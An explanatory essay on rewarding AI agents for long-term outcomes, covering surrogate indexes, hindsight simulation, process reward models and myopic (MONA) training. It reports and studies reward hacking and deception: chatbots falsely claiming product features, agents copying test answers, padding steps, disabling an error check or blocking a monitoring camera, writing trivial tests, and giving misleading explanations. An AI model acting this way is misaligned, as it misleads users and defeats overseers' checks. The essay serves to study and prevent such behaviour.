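Online platforms have more experience than almost anyone with judging actions before their consequences are known, because the large ones run at least 10,000 short experiments a year but care about effects over months or years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Most did not think it common for an effect to be positive in the short run and negative in the long run, or the reverse.

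The evidence for this view is good but not spectacular. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) used experiments at Netflix and found that the index agreed with two-month measurements about 95% of the time. But about 79% of those measurements showed no significant effect, so a rule of never launching anything would also have been right at least 79% of the time. About one in five of the changes that would have been launched based on the index did not merit a launch according to the two-month measurements. The index also missed 35% of the changes that did merit one.

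The short-term and long-term effects of an action are sometimes opposite, especially when a change affects the quality of what people see. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed some quality controls, including the one against clickbait, from its ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. An agent trained on one month of activity would have learned to remove the controls.

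### Why optimising a surrogate can break it

The rarity of reversals is less reassuring for a trainer than for a product manager. People designed those product changes for ordinary reasons, whereas reinforcement learning tries a vast range of behaviour and strengthens whatever raises the surrogate. It is therefore likely to find the unusual behaviour that raises the surrogate without improving the outcome.

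Suppose a pupil's score on a weekly test is S = U + G, where U is understanding and G is skill at guessing what the test will ask. The outcome that matters is next year's exam result, Y, which depends only on understanding, so Y = U. Among past pupils, U and G varied independently, with variances of 9 and 1. A regression of exam results on weekly scores then has a slope of 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, and the weekly test looks like an excellent surrogate for the exam.

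Now a trainer rewards a tutoring agent for weekly scores. Drilling pupils on likely questions is easier than teaching the subject, so the agent does that, raising G by 10 points and leaving U unchanged. The surrogate predicts a 9-point gain in the exam, but the actual gain is zero. The past data were correct, but scores then differed mostly because pupils understood different amounts, and the agent introduced a new reason for them to differ. Anyone who knew which pupils had used the agent could now predict exam results better than from weekly scores alone, which the surrogate condition rules out.

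A participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop gave a real-world example. A platform may find that people who are active 7 days after a change tend to be active after 60 days too. If a team then sends everyone a notification every 7 days, activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before.

Optimising a surrogate can still succeed when there is little room to game it. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to estimate effects on revenue over 18 months. After the first month, its estimates were indistinguishable from those based on the real 18-month revenue. A policy that optimised the index detectably beat the status quo, but one that optimised raw revenue from the first one to six months did not. However, a targeting policy only chooses which customers get an offer, while an agent that writes its own messages and code has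 far more ways to inflate the early numbers.

### Showing the judge a simulated outcome

Liang and colleagues try to avoid rewarding a chatbot for raising users' expectations. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision. A world model, which predicts what happens next, then generates the outcome. The judge sees this outcome before rating the chatbot, and training uses that rating as usual.

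The world model must not rely on the chatbot's claims. One way to ensure this is to leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt. If the chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, the simulated customer buys it, discovers that it doesn't and gives a low rating. Liang and colleagues argue that the world model doesn't need to be accurate, as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the user.

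They also prove a bound on how much the judge misses if the simulation stops after N steps. The comparison between two courses of action is then off by at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards at one step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a γ of 0.99, the limit is about 36 after 100 steps and 0.004 after 1,000, compared with a maximum possible return of 100. The bound covers only what happens after the simulation stops. It doesn't cover mistakes within the simulation.

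The experiments involved shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each setting had ten categories, such as televisions and laptops for shopping. In each conversation the customer had three options, each with a price and eight features, and needed one particular feature. The customer had to ask the chatbot about the features, while the chatbot could see the full list, in which some were marked as unspecified.

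The chatbots were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, served as both the judge and the world model in the main experiments. For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 preference pairs for training and 1,000 for validation. For each pair, the simulated customer visited two shops and chose the chatbot that had given better service. The researchers tested the results on 1,200 further examples.

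They measured the customer's real benefit, or utility, as follows:

- A customer who buys nothing gets 0.
- A customer whose purchase lacks the required feature gets −1.
- A customer whose purchase has the feature gets the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

In one example, the customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both had 8K resolution and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B cost $1,010, but its resolution was unspecified. Buying C would give a utility of 1, and buying A would give 0.77. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

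The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The researchers trained the model with PPO and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the preference pairs without a separate reward model. In these runs the simulation revealed only part of the relevant information, as real experience would.

| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
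|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, simulated hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, simulated hindsight from the chatbot's own, weaker model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, simulated hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Satisfaction rose throughout training with immediate ratings, while utility fell. A utility of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed, because only that result scores below zero. Hindsight ratings made utility positive, even with the weaker world model. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern in the restaurant and course settings.

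The effect also spread beyond the task. Training Llama-3-8B only on shopping raised its average score on a set of hallucination tests from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight, but lowered it to 0.43 with immediate ratings. The change is modest, but it suggests that the models learned something about honesty in general as well as about the shopping task.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants chose what to ask, read answers the model had generated in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

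| Measure | Immediate ratings | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. A trainer who had only the ratings from before that point would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. This is the strongest evidence in the study because the ratings came from real people, although their purchases were not real.

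The training relied on simulated judges. In a separate check, the judge's preference matched that of most human participants in all ten scenarios, but this is a small sample. A judge that agreed with people only 75% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of matching them in all ten. The consequences also extended only one decision ahead, with the customer buying something and finding out whether it had a feature. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not capture longer chains of cause and effect. If each step of a simulation has a 95% chance of being right and errors are never corrected, the chance that every step is right is about 60% over 10 steps and 8% over 50.

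A simulation may also leave out what would have happened after a different choice. In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and suitable models cost $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that only the $950 model was suitable. The customer bought it, found that the racks were adjustable, and had no reason to complain.

Hiding the chatbot's words from the world model doesn't protect against every error either. If the world model overestimates how long a cheap brand lasts, training will favour recommending that brand, even if the chatbot describes the brand honestly. Approval that depends on outcomes can also bring back reward hacking, a problem for the myopic methods discussed later.

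### Running the future of a program quickly

Software developers can sometimes learn the later consequences of their code early by making the later changes now. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has an agent write a program and then extend its own code through several rounds of new requirements. The benchmark has 36 problems, with 196 rounds in total. The agent isn't told the later requirements in advance and never sees the tests. In one problem, it writes a search tool for Python files, then has to add support for two more programming languages, and for another three in the fifth round. Code that assumes Python throughout can pass the first round, but it forces major rewrites later.

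Across 15 models, the share of rounds that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the average cost of a round more than doubled. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test in 14.8% of rounds, counting tests carried over from earlier rounds. No model completed a whole problem without failing a test. These figures don't show how much of the decline came from poor early design, because later rounds may also be harder and agents always continued from their own code.

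Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code directly, using an erosion score: the share of a program's complexity found in functions with more than ten independent paths. The score rose in 77% of the agents' attempts, compared with 53% of 473 human-written repositories. It averaged 0.68 for the agents and 0.34 for the repositories. The comparison is rough because a round of the benchmark and a change to a repository aren't equal amounts of work.

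Erosion is itself a surrogate for how hard the code will be to change, so a trainer should be careful with it. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad coding habits, the average erosion of its code fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of rounds in which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Chance may explain some of that drop, which amounts to only 11 rounds, but the tidier code didn't bring the expected improvement in test results.

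A better reward would score an agent's first design by how well it handles the changes in later rounds. GPT-5.5 took about six minutes per round, so even the longest problems, with eight rounds, take less than an hour. The trainer can run the code, so no model has to predict whether it works. But someone still has to invent the future requirements, and the agent may learn to prepare for the kinds of change that trainers tend to invent.

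### Outcomes that are irreversible or happen once

Each of these methods needs evidence from similar cases. The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop agreed that validating a surrogate index requires at least some long-run experiments, and that an index for one kind of change can be badly wrong for another. Platforms also tend to stop experiments that go badly, so their long-run records contain few harmful changes. A trainer would therefore have the least evidence about the actions it is most important to discourage.

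An action that happens once, such as advising a government to leave a treaty, may have no comparable record. A simulator can still predict an outcome, but nobody can check the prediction against earlier cases. Common actions that rarely cause disasters are also hard to judge. To be 95% confident that an action causes a disaster less than once in 1,000 times, a trainer needs about 3,000 cases without one. If even one disaster would be unacceptable, the trainer can't collect those cases by trying the action.

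The trainer still has to rely on foresight, but can make it harder to manipulate by having the judge record a prediction before hearing the agent's argument. This keeps the prediction separate from the agent's words, as Liang and colleagues' world model does. But the judge will also miss any true and relevant information that only the agent has.

The trainer can also reward precautions that a judge can check immediately. Before an agent deletes an archive, for example, the judge can see whether it made a backup and asked for permission, without knowing whether anyone will ever need the files. Such a reward will sometimes discourage a deletion that would have done no harm, but this is usually acceptable when a mistake would be permanent.

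## Supervising the steps instead of the result

Process-based feedback extends checks like the one on the agent's backup to every step of a task, so the trainer doesn't have to wait for the result.

### How to build a process reward model

People can't judge every step of every training attempt, so developers train a model to imitate their judgements. They build and use such a process reward model (PRM) as follows:

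1. They divide each trajectory into steps. In a written solution to a mathematics problem, a step is usually one line. For an agent, it is usually one turn: a message or command, together with the environment's response.
2. People, or another AI model, label a sample of the steps, for example as good, bad or neutral.
3. The developers train a network on these labels. Given the task and the work so far, it learns to output the probability that the latest step is good.
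4. They use the scores to pick the best of several finished attempts, or as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Picking the best attempt requires a single score for each. A common rule multiplies the probabilities of the steps:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the probability that the first step is good, and n is the number of steps. The rule penalizes long attempts. An attempt with 100 steps, each 99% likely to be good, scores 0.37, while an attempt with five steps, each 85% likely to be good, scores 0.44. Using the lowest step score as the attempt's score avoids this.

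When reinforcement learning supervises the steps, the agent gets a reward at the end of each one. An attempt with 100 turns provides 100 rewards instead of one, and a low score on turn 3 shows the trainer where the problem was. An outcome reward model (ORM), by contrast, learns to predict whether the final result is right.

### The argument for supervising process

Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, which built the AI research assistant Elicit, argue for this approach in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022). They point out that people already trust some work because of how it was done. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go by, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan and used well-understood parts.

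One argument for supervising the steps is that AI systems that learn only from outcomes will improve faster at tasks with quick feedback, such as persuading people in short conversations, than at tasks where outcome data is expensive or impossible to get, such as forecasting over decades, making policy and doing AI alignment research. To train an AI business adviser on process, a developer would have it imitate decisions that look good to a supervisor before the results are known, and would give the supervisor AI tools for examining each option.

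Their safety argument is that a measured outcome can't fully distinguish what is good from what only seems good. A capable enough system may find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the work. If the reward never depends on the measurement, corrupting the measurement earns the system no reward. This protection holds only if an action's reward also doesn't depend on the ratings of later steps, which is the idea behind myopic training.

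Stuhlmüller and Byun are right that a judge can rate a step without seeing how the task ends. But the judge's idea of a good step usually comes from past results. Engineers learned how to check a telescope's parts from earlier spacecraft that worked or failed. In a field where few results have come back, a supervisor may have firm views about good process but little evidence for them. Rating a step in advance is also a form of foresight feedback, so an agent can earn reward by making a step look better than it is.

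### Two tests in mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. It used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with whole-number answers. In the outcome-based version, the model learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer. In the process-based version, it learned to imitate worked solutions written by people.

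The model generated 96 solutions for each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one. To train the PRM, people marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. The last column of the table is the share of correct final answers that were reached with at least one wrong step.

| Training | Choice among solutions | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite right answer |
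|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning with the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The two kinds of training produced similar numbers of wrong answers, although final answers need only one to four tokens of human input per problem and worked solutions need hundreds. They differed in the reasoning they produced. For example, one model trained on final answers reached the correct answer, that a man uses 12 face masks, after writing that "there are 2 days in a day". The figures for wrong steps are rough, since they come from 200 solutions per model and the raters often disagreed. The 3.5% would be 0.5% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw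 it, and 6.5% if one rater was enough.

The ORM also reduced wrong steps, even though it was trained only on final answers. Its scores agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels 77% of the time, probably because recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer. In other fields, bad conduct can improve the result. For example, manipulating users can raise their reported satisfaction.

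*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger comparison at OpenAI, which used models based on GPT-4 and the harder problems of the MATH dataset. Labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive if the step was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made none, and negative otherwise. The researchers mostly chose to label solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, this selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

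Given 1,860 generated solutions to each of 500 problems, the process reward model (PRM) chose a correct one for 78.2% of the problems. The outcome reward model (ORM) did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the PRM's lead over both grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the PRM got 72.9% right, the ORM 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%.

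The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the researchers also trained small ones on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Step labels still worked better at every amount of data. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) called this a "negative alignment tax" in mathematics, meaning that the safer method also performed better, but cautioned that the result might not generalise to other fields.

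Neither study tested whether judges can evaluate steps without relying on the outcome. Uesato and colleagues gave their labellers a reference solution, Lightman and colleagues gave theirs the correct final answer, and both teams used final answers to grade the models. Lightman's team used the PRM only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

### Step labels computed from final answers

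Human labels are expensive, so researchers looked for ways to compute them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. To label a step, they have a model continue the solution from that point N times, and a program compares the final answers with the known one. This gives two possible labels:

hard label = 1 if any continuation reaches the right answer, otherwise 0

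soft label = (number of continuations that reach the right answer) / N

In the experiments, N is 8, so a step from which three of the eight continuations succeed gets a hard label of 1 or a soft label of 0.375.

Reinforcement learning with a PRM trained on the hard labels raised the accuracy of the small model Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training with one ORM reward per solution raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%, so scoring the steps added about two percentage points on each benchmark.

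Nobody has to label anything by hand, but the computation grows with the square of the task's length. Labelling an early step means finishing almost the whole task N times. Over all n steps of an attempt, this requires

N × n(n − 1) / 2

extra steps. With N at 8, that is 360 for a solution of 10 steps and 39,600 for a task of 100. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) avoids the continuations by extracting step scores from a model trained on whole answers. It uses nearly 39 times less computation than Math-Shepherd, but still needs to know which answers were right.

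Whether a model reaches the right answer from a step is an imperfect test of that step, because a strong model may recover from a mistake and a weak one may fail after a sound step. To measure how much this matters, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained PRMs on three kinds of label. They then tested how well each PRM could find the first wrong step in a solution and choose among eight solutions. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of a PRM's accuracy on solutions with a mistake and on solutions without one.

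| Source of the step labels | Training samples | Finding wrong steps (F1) | Right answers when choosing among eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations checked against the known answer | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Another AI model's judgement | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human judgement | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were best for finding mistakes and worst for choosing answers, although the differences in the last column are small. Zhang and colleagues explain that the answer-choosing test gives full credit to a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty steps, so a PRM that gives such solutions low scores can lose points. These solutions also became more common as the problems got harder. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reports that its automatic labels beat human ones, but its test also graded final answers, so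 the result doesn't show that automatic labels are better for finding bad steps.

The name "process reward" therefore covers two kinds of score. Outcome-derived scores spread a final result over the steps that led to it. They make the signal denser, though the theorem of Jia and colleagues suggests that the statistical gain can be limited, and nobody can compute them until the result arrives. Judge-based scores assess the step itself, so they are available immediately and are the only kind that helps when the outcome is years away or will never be observed.

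Scores derived from outcomes also miss whatever the outcome check misses. Suppose a coding agent finds the file of expected test results and copies them into its program. Nearly every continuation from that point passes the tests, so the copying step gets close to the highest possible score. A judge who reads the step can see that the agent copied the results.

### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards

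*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, lists process reward models (PRMs) among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, they are hard to check, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a model trained against a PRM inevitably learns to exploit it, and retraining the PRM takes more computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek still found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, and cautions that its failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

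A later paper, *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), helps explain the exploitation. Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards of all later steps, so a model can raise its total by repeating steps that the PRM overrates. If each of these steps scores 0.9, ten of them add 9 and twenty add 18. The paper identifies this sum as the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs, and training with it collapsed almost at once in the team's experiments. The team instead used the lowest score among the remaining steps, which padding can't raise. Other loopholes remain. In one run in *Logs of PURE*, the team's training records, a different way of calculating the baseline favoured answers with fewer steps, and the model learned to write each answer as one enormous step.

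Checking some final answers also helped. In the logs, a model trained on 8,000 problems averaged 53.3% on five benchmarks when the trainer checked the final answers for 800 of them, 48.3% when it checked 80, and 50.9% when it checked them all. Part of the lead from checking 800 may be chance. But if the pattern held for long tasks, a trainer could rely on step scores for most attempts and wait for the outcome of only a few.

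DeepSeek's verdict concerns tasks whose final answers a program can check easily, where an imperfect judge of steps adds little. When results take two years, an imperfect judge may be the only source of feedback. Steps are also easier to define for agents, because each command can count as one. The other two problems, judging steps correctly and keeping agents from exploiting the judge, remain. Stuhlmüller and Byun had expected developers to return to training on outcomes, because training a whole system on its results can almost always improve any single measure of success.

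### Step rewards for agents

Researchers returned to step rewards as their attention moved from mathematics to agents. Sparse feedback was still the basic problem. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), for example, starts from a set-up in which only the last token of the whole trajectory receives a reward. No single reward scheme suits every agent. In a study described in Chen and colleagues' survey, small models benefited from rewards introduced in stages, while larger ones learned faster from simple dense rewards.

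Many of the new methods derive their scores from the final result. *AttnSR* (2026) replays an attempt through the agent's network and examines the attention weights, which determine how much each part of the text draws on earlier parts. It works backwards from the last step to estimate which earlier steps mattered, then rewards or penalizes them according to the result. *TRACE* (2026) rewards the individual turns of agents that search for information. It avoids a trained PRM because the PRM's scores may drift away from the correctness of the final answer, and it reports that agents start improving earlier and learn faster. Neither method works without a final result.

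Other methods rely on a judge. Zhang's survey describes TARL, in which a language model rates every turn of a tool-using agent. It also describes a design by Wei and colleagues in which a program checks the turns it can verify and a language model scores the rest, such as planning and communication. The combination did significantly better than either source alone. Chen and colleagues cover SWE-TRACE, which scores the steps of software-engineering agents against written criteria. These results suggest that a judge's scores add useful information where checks are possible. They are weaker evidence about tasks where nothing can be checked, because the judge's mistakes would go uncorrected.

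### Where judging each step breaks down

Judge-based scores depend on the judge knowing what a good step is. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a computer chip developer, who can improve a layout by measuring its power consumption and area, but would need detailed expertise to judge each design decision. A judge may also mark down a good step because it is unfamiliar, which limits the agent to methods the judge already understands.

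The judge doesn't have to be able to do the whole task, though, and AI judges can be much better than the PRMs above. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model, scored 87.9 at finding wrong steps with no special training for it. But mathematical mistakes are unusually clear-cut. Long-horizon training would need a judge for work more like METR's judgement tasks, on which models did much worse.

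Labelling also takes more work as tasks get longer. The solutions in Lightman and colleagues' data had about 11 labelled steps each, while an agent may take 100 turns or more. Their labellers saved effort by stopping at the first mistake. This makes sense for a proof, where later steps rest on the error, but it works badly for agents. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of its steps makes the first one after about 100 steps on average. In a 1,000-step task, a labeller who stopped there would typically miss most of the work, including whether the agent noticed the mistake and repaired it.

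A trainer can use AI judges to reduce the cost per label and can check only a random sample of steps. If the judge sees 10% of the steps, it has an 88% chance of catching misconduct that involves 20 steps, but only a 10% chance of catching a single bad step. Sampling therefore works best if the judge also checks every action that could do irreversible harm, such as deletions and payments.

A more basic difficulty is that acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable sequence. Suppose the shop's agent exports the customer table as a backup, saves it in a shared folder, and later opens that folder to a supplier who needs the price list. There is a good reason for each step, but together they disclose every customer's address. OpenAI has reported a sequence of this kind, discussed later. Reasonable steps can also make hardly any progress. Early in their labelling, Lightman and colleagues found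 that solutions often got stuck in endless neutral steps of this sort.

The judge can guard against this by reading the history and checking what the latest step does in combination with earlier ones. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) criticises PRMs that score each step in isolation and makes the reward for a step depend on the steps before it. It also ties the reward to the final outcome. A trainer on slow tasks can't do that, but can still make the reward depend on the history. *HISR* (2026) scores whole segments of a task, one for each sub-goal, because single turns can be too small a unit. A judge that scores segments would be more likely to notice that the supplier now has the address list, provided the backup and the open folder fall in the same segment. Otherwise someone still has to review the whole trajectory, which may be too long to review reliably.

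The reasoning an agent writes down may not be what drove its action. Uesato and colleagues note that most of a language model's reasoning may happen inside the network, and that this matters especially where a model could deceive. An agent might write that it chose a supplier for its low price when it had another reason. Rewarding good explanations would then teach the agent to write them without necessarily improving how it chooses suppliers.

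For agents, the judge can largely avoid this by ignoring the explanation and scoring the action and its visible effects, such as a deleted file, which the explanation can't change. But the action alone doesn't reveal the agent's goal, and a harmful plan may consist of ordinary actions until the last one. Stuhlmüller and Byun propose building systems from small components with clear roles, so that little hidden reasoning happens between checked steps. Their proposal has become harder to adopt since 2022, because much of developers' progress now comes from models that reason at length before they act.

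## Limiting how far ahead training looks

A trainer who scores every step usually adds the scores together, so a high score on step 40 also makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did on step 3. The agent can therefore learn to do something on step 3 that makes the judge on step 40 too generous. Myopic training removes this link by making an action more likely only if its own score, or the scores within a few steps of it, were high.

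### Hacks that take more than one step

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) divides reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent earns a high return through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work.

Suppose the shop's agent narrows the nightly error check in the morning and installs faulty code in the afternoon. Narrowing the check earns no reward by itself, and the faulty code would normally fail the check, but together the two actions produce a night with no reported errors.

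Reward hacks that take many steps are harder to catch. The number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length, early steps can weaken the evaluation of later ones, and a long sequence can lead to situations that the judge has never seen. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward once they notice the hack, but myopic training is meant to work even when nobody notices.

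### Approval-directed agents

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an early version of the idea in 2014. He imagined an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed chess program plays the moves most likely to win, whereas Arthur would play the moves Hugh would think best, even if a stronger player would see better ones.

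Arthur's decisions are therefore only as good as the weaker of the two, but Christiano expected mistakes to do less damage. A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal pursues it anyway and has a reason to hide the problem from anyone who might correct it. If Hugh is tired and rates actions superficially, Arthur's work gets sloppy, and Hugh will probably notice. Christiano hoped developers could start with a simple agent and a simple overseer and strengthen both together.

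Hugh's ratings have to reflect what is at stake. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.995 and a fatal crossing 0, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour has 0.995, so Arthur takes the detour.

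Christiano described how an agent chooses its actions, whereas myopic training is a way of updating an agent. It may or may not produce an agent that chooses the way Arthur does.

### Three training objectives

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action at step t that maximises the expected value of

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

up to the end of the episode. Purely myopic training sets γ to 0 and keeps only the first term:

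rₜ

An agent trained this way has no reason to read the documentation or write a test, since neither pays off at once. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, adds a second term:

rₜ + Aₜ

Here Aₜ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on people's ratings, a hand-written rule or a research project. But the estimate must not depend on what happened after the agent acted. This excludes step scores computed from final answers, such as Math-Shepherd's.

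To apply the method, a developer cuts each recorded trajectory into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each reward and runs a standard algorithm. The policy-gradient estimate then becomes

ĝ = Σₜ (rₜ + Aₜ − bₜ) × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

with a separate multiplier for every action. In the earlier example of an agent that deletes a file it needs, training would make only the deletion less likely, provided the overseer recognises the mistake.

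Like any method that uses a judge's score, MONA doesn't require the trainer to wait for the result of the task. But an agent still needs eleven months to reach the eleventh month of a real project, so a trainer who wants to train on late steps sooner would have to start some attempts from saved or simulated midpoints. MONA allows this because it doesn't use the final result.

### What each agent has a reason to control

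Farquhar and colleagues state the difference as a theorem about incentives. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if it could get more reward by controlling it directly. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, this requires a path that runs from the action, through the variable, to a reward that counts in the objective. For an episode that ends at step T, the theorem gives:

- An ordinary agent choosing its action at step t has an incentive to control every state from sₜ to s_T and every reward from rₜ to r_T.
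- A MONA agent has an incentive to control only sₜ, rₜ and Aₜ, where sₜ is the state that the action directly affects.

The proof traces the causal paths from an action to the rewards. An action changes the current state, which changes the next state, and so on to the last reward. MONA leaves the later rewards out of the objective for this action, so the proof excludes the paths to them.

A MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval Aₜ by making its present action look better to the overseer than it is, but it has no incentive to act now to get a better rating later. The theorem also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because it only covers what training rewards. An agent may still carry over habits from earlier training, or stumble into a multi-step hack whose first steps happen to look good.

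### The camera gridworld

The simplest test of the idea is a small grid with an agent, two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. In the standard version, the grid is 4 by 4 and an episode lasts at most 50 steps.

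Suppose the honest route takes 8 steps and the hack takes 15. With γ at 1, the returns are

honest route: 1 − 8 × 0.01 = 0.92

hack: 2 − 15 × 0.01 = 1.85

so ordinary training prefers the hack. It would do so even if the hack were much slower, because a second box is worth 100 steps and the episode has only 50. By the designers' own measure, which subtracts 1 for the second box, the hack is worth −0.15.

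The researchers based the approval on each state's value to a policy that does the task honestly. An honest first step leaves 7 steps to go, so the new state has a value of 0.93. A first step towards blocking the camera leads away from the hole and leaves an honest policy 9 steps to go, so that state has a value of 0.91.

| First step | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Towards an honest finish | 0.92 | −0.01 + 0.93 = 0.92 |
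| Towards blocking the camera | 1.85 | −0.01 + 0.91 = 0.90 |

The MONA column never includes the second box, so the honest step scores slightly higher. The overseer doesn't need to know that blocking the camera is a hack, because the step merely looks like a detour. MONA removes the agent's reason to set up the hack, but if the agent somehow started next to the hole with the camera already blocked and one box in, it would still push in the second box, because that reward is immediate.

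The experiments matched the arithmetic, with an agent that had an optimisation horizon of one step doing the task honestly and agents with long horizons blocking the camera. The result also held for neural networks trained with PPO. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates using the original team's released data from those runs. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent hacked in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%. This calculation checks the published figures but doesn't independently replicate them.

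Another run in the original experiments started from an agent that always hacked, and training with MONA stopped the hacking. This is useful evidence because the agent had already learned the hack, so MONA didn't succeed merely by keeping the agent from discovering it.

### Two experiments with language models

The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024. Each task had two steps. Both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also affected the first.

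In the programming task, the agent first wrote ten tests for a problem stated in plain language, then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code was scored by the share of the agent's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. The researchers told the agent to act as a bad programmer because the model was already so good at these problems that training would otherwise have improved it little.

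After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later it wrote tests that code could pass by returning a constant. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests, and its sorting function worked correctly. The same pattern appeared across ten runs of each method.

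In the second task, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers had generated the data so that the "correct" decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most

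0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

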